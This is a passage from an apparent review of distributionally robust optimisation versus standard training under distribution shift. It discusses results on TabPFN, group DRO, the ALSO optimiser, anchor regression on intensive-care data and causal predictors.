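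TabPFN matched χ²-DRO's worst-group score on the five benchmarks without any robust training, and its mean score was almost 4 points higher. Kim and colleagues also trained a small part of the pretrained TabPFN, using either the ordinary average loss or a χ² objective with one of four radii. The average loss gave a worst-group score of 47.3, the smallest radius gave 47.2, and the three larger radii gave about 37. The choice of model does not explain this difference, because both objectives adjusted the same part of the same model.

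Group DRO did far better, even when Kim and colleagues had to guess the groups. They clustered TabPFN's internal representations of the training rows separately for each outcome, then adjusted 0.016% of the model's parameters to reduce the loss in the worst cluster. This raised the worst-group score on the benchmarks from 47.9 to 72.6. When they repeated the experiment with five choices of which parameters to adjust, the worst-group score was between 45 and 49 with ERM and between 67 and 73 with DRO.

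The last row of the table suggests that knowing the groups matters more than optimising for the worst case. TabICL, another pretrained model, was given a context that balanced the groups. It did about as well as group DRO without a worst-case objective.

Estimating the groups by clustering is less reliable than knowing them. When Kim and colleagues used eight clusters per outcome instead of two, the score on the benchmarks fell from 72.6 to 61.4. For the model trained in Massachusetts and tested in Michigan, using estimated groups lowered the worst-group score from 71.9 to 66.4, while using the true groups raised it to 76.4. They suggest that the clusters did not match the groups in the test.

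None of this shows that robust methods help when the relation stays fixed. The groups depend on the outcome, so changing their proportions generally changes the distribution of Y given X. In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, a hidden attribute agrees with the outcome in 90% of the training data and 50% of the test data, so the probability that Y = 1 among people with the attribute falls from 0.9 to 0.5. One of the inputs almost reveals the attribute, so the distribution of Y given X changes too, even though the distribution within each group stays the same. In these tests, group DRO guards against this kind of concept shift.

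The study's only regression evidence comes from a simulation in which both the mix of groups and the distributions within them changed. As the training data became less balanced, TabPFN's error rose faster in the worst group than on average. Group DRO with estimated groups reduced this effect for both squared and absolute error.

### Tuning, choice of set and scoring

Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, defend DRO by blaming its poor benchmark results on the training algorithms. Most general DRO methods use simple gradient steps, whereas neural networks usually learn better with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Comparisons between DRO and standard training may therefore partly measure the difference between optimisers.

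Feoktistov and colleagues' own algorithm, ALSO, uses Adam and changes the adversary's weights gradually, because a high loss early in training may only mean that the network has not yet learned an example. A Kullback–Leibler penalty keeps all the weight from moving to a single group. They report that ALSO outperformed both ordinary training and earlier DRO methods on several kinds of task, including prediction from tabular data. Their experiments concern imbalanced and varied data in general, so the results support the complaint about optimisers more than any claim about covariate shift.

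Wang and colleagues found that tuning matters more than the ambiguity set, which partly supports this defence. The finding also means that a small advantage for DRO over ERM is weak evidence for DRO unless the ERM model was tuned as carefully.

Duan and colleagues argue that a set should contain the changes a user expects in a particular task, and they built one with separate limits for covariate and concept shift. They tested it on the retailer's customers and on about 8,000 intensive-care patients, where the model learned from three regions of the United States and predicted deaths in the fourth. Both tasks are classification, scored by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

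| Method | Customers who leave | Deaths in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.659 | 0.852 |
| Mixup | 0.660 | 0.881 |
| Group DRO | 0.670 | 0.868 |
| DRO with limits on both shifts | 0.689 | 0.914 |

The last method scored highest in all six months of customer data and all four hospital regions. These results are more favourable to DRO than those of Wang and colleagues, and they show that a set designed for the task can improve average as well as worst-case performance. Some of the gain may come from smoother predictions. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples and has no adversary, achieved almost half of the improvement on the intensive care data but almost none on the customer data.

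Duan and colleagues think that the hospital data mainly contain covariate shift, which would explain why most methods gained more there. But the two tasks also differ in their models, sample sizes and inputs, so this explanation is tentative. The choice of model also mattered. In a separate comparison on the retailer's data, boosted trees trained with ERM scored 0.686 after the campaign, against 0.676 for a neural network.

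Another objection is that DRO is designed to keep worst-case risk low, so it may perform worse on average and still do its job. Duan and colleagues recommend reporting both average and worst-case results, and testing a model on a series of increasingly strong shifts. They measure the strength of a shift by training a classifier to distinguish source from target inputs. If its error rate is ε, the distance is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and 1.6 when it is wrong 10% of the time.

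This is a fair reply to a comparison of averages on one mild target. But it does not explain the results between states, where the divergence-based methods had both lower mean scores and lower worst-group scores than the ERM network.

In regression, noise can distort worst-case scores as Londschien describes for worst-case fitting. Suppose the residuals at one hospital have mean 0 and variance 4, and those at another have mean 1 and variance 1. The hospitals' risks are then 4 and 2. If the variance is all noise, the worst-case score stays at 4 even if a better model reduces the second hospital's mean residual to 0. A score based on regret or on mean residuals would show the improvement.

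### Regression data and causal predictors

Field tests of robust regression are much rarer. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, by Londschien and others, is one of the best because it uses real shifts between hospitals and a continuous outcome, creatinine. Where a stronger anchor penalty helped, the gains were small, about 1% to 3%.

These gains suggest that the relation changed between hospitals or that the model was wrong, although a penalty can also help by reducing overfitting. If only the inputs differed and the model class contained f*, the average residual of f* would be zero in every hospital. With unlimited data, f* would then be the best fit for every penalty from 1 upwards, and raising the penalty could not help. The gains may be small because the relation changed little, or because it changed in ways that did not appear in the training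 hospitals, like the new knockouts in the gene data of Kostin and colleagues.

In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested the stronger idea that, if causal mechanisms stay fixed, a model using only the causes of an outcome might transfer better than one using every available input. They selected causal inputs for 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, then trained models in one domain and tested them in another. In every task, the models with all the inputs were more accurate in both the old domain and the new one. The drop in accuracy between domains was no smaller for the causal models.

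This result agrees with the theory of causal predictors better than it may seem to. In the earlier drug example, least squares beat the causal coefficient unless the shift was large. Non-causal inputs still carry information, so dropping them improves prediction only if the shift makes them misleading enough. Nastl and Hardt's tasks apparently did not contain such shifts. Their test cannot show that the causal mechanisms changed, since a hidden common cause can alter the observed relation while every mechanism stays the same.

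A researcher can instead keep the relation fixed by splitting one dataset according to its inputs alone. Shen and Meinshausen did this in their tests of engression, and the word-similarity test of marginal DRO nearly met the same condition. The good results in both cases show that particular methods can help when the relation stays fixed, but not how often it stays fixed when the data come from a new hospital, state or marketing campaign.
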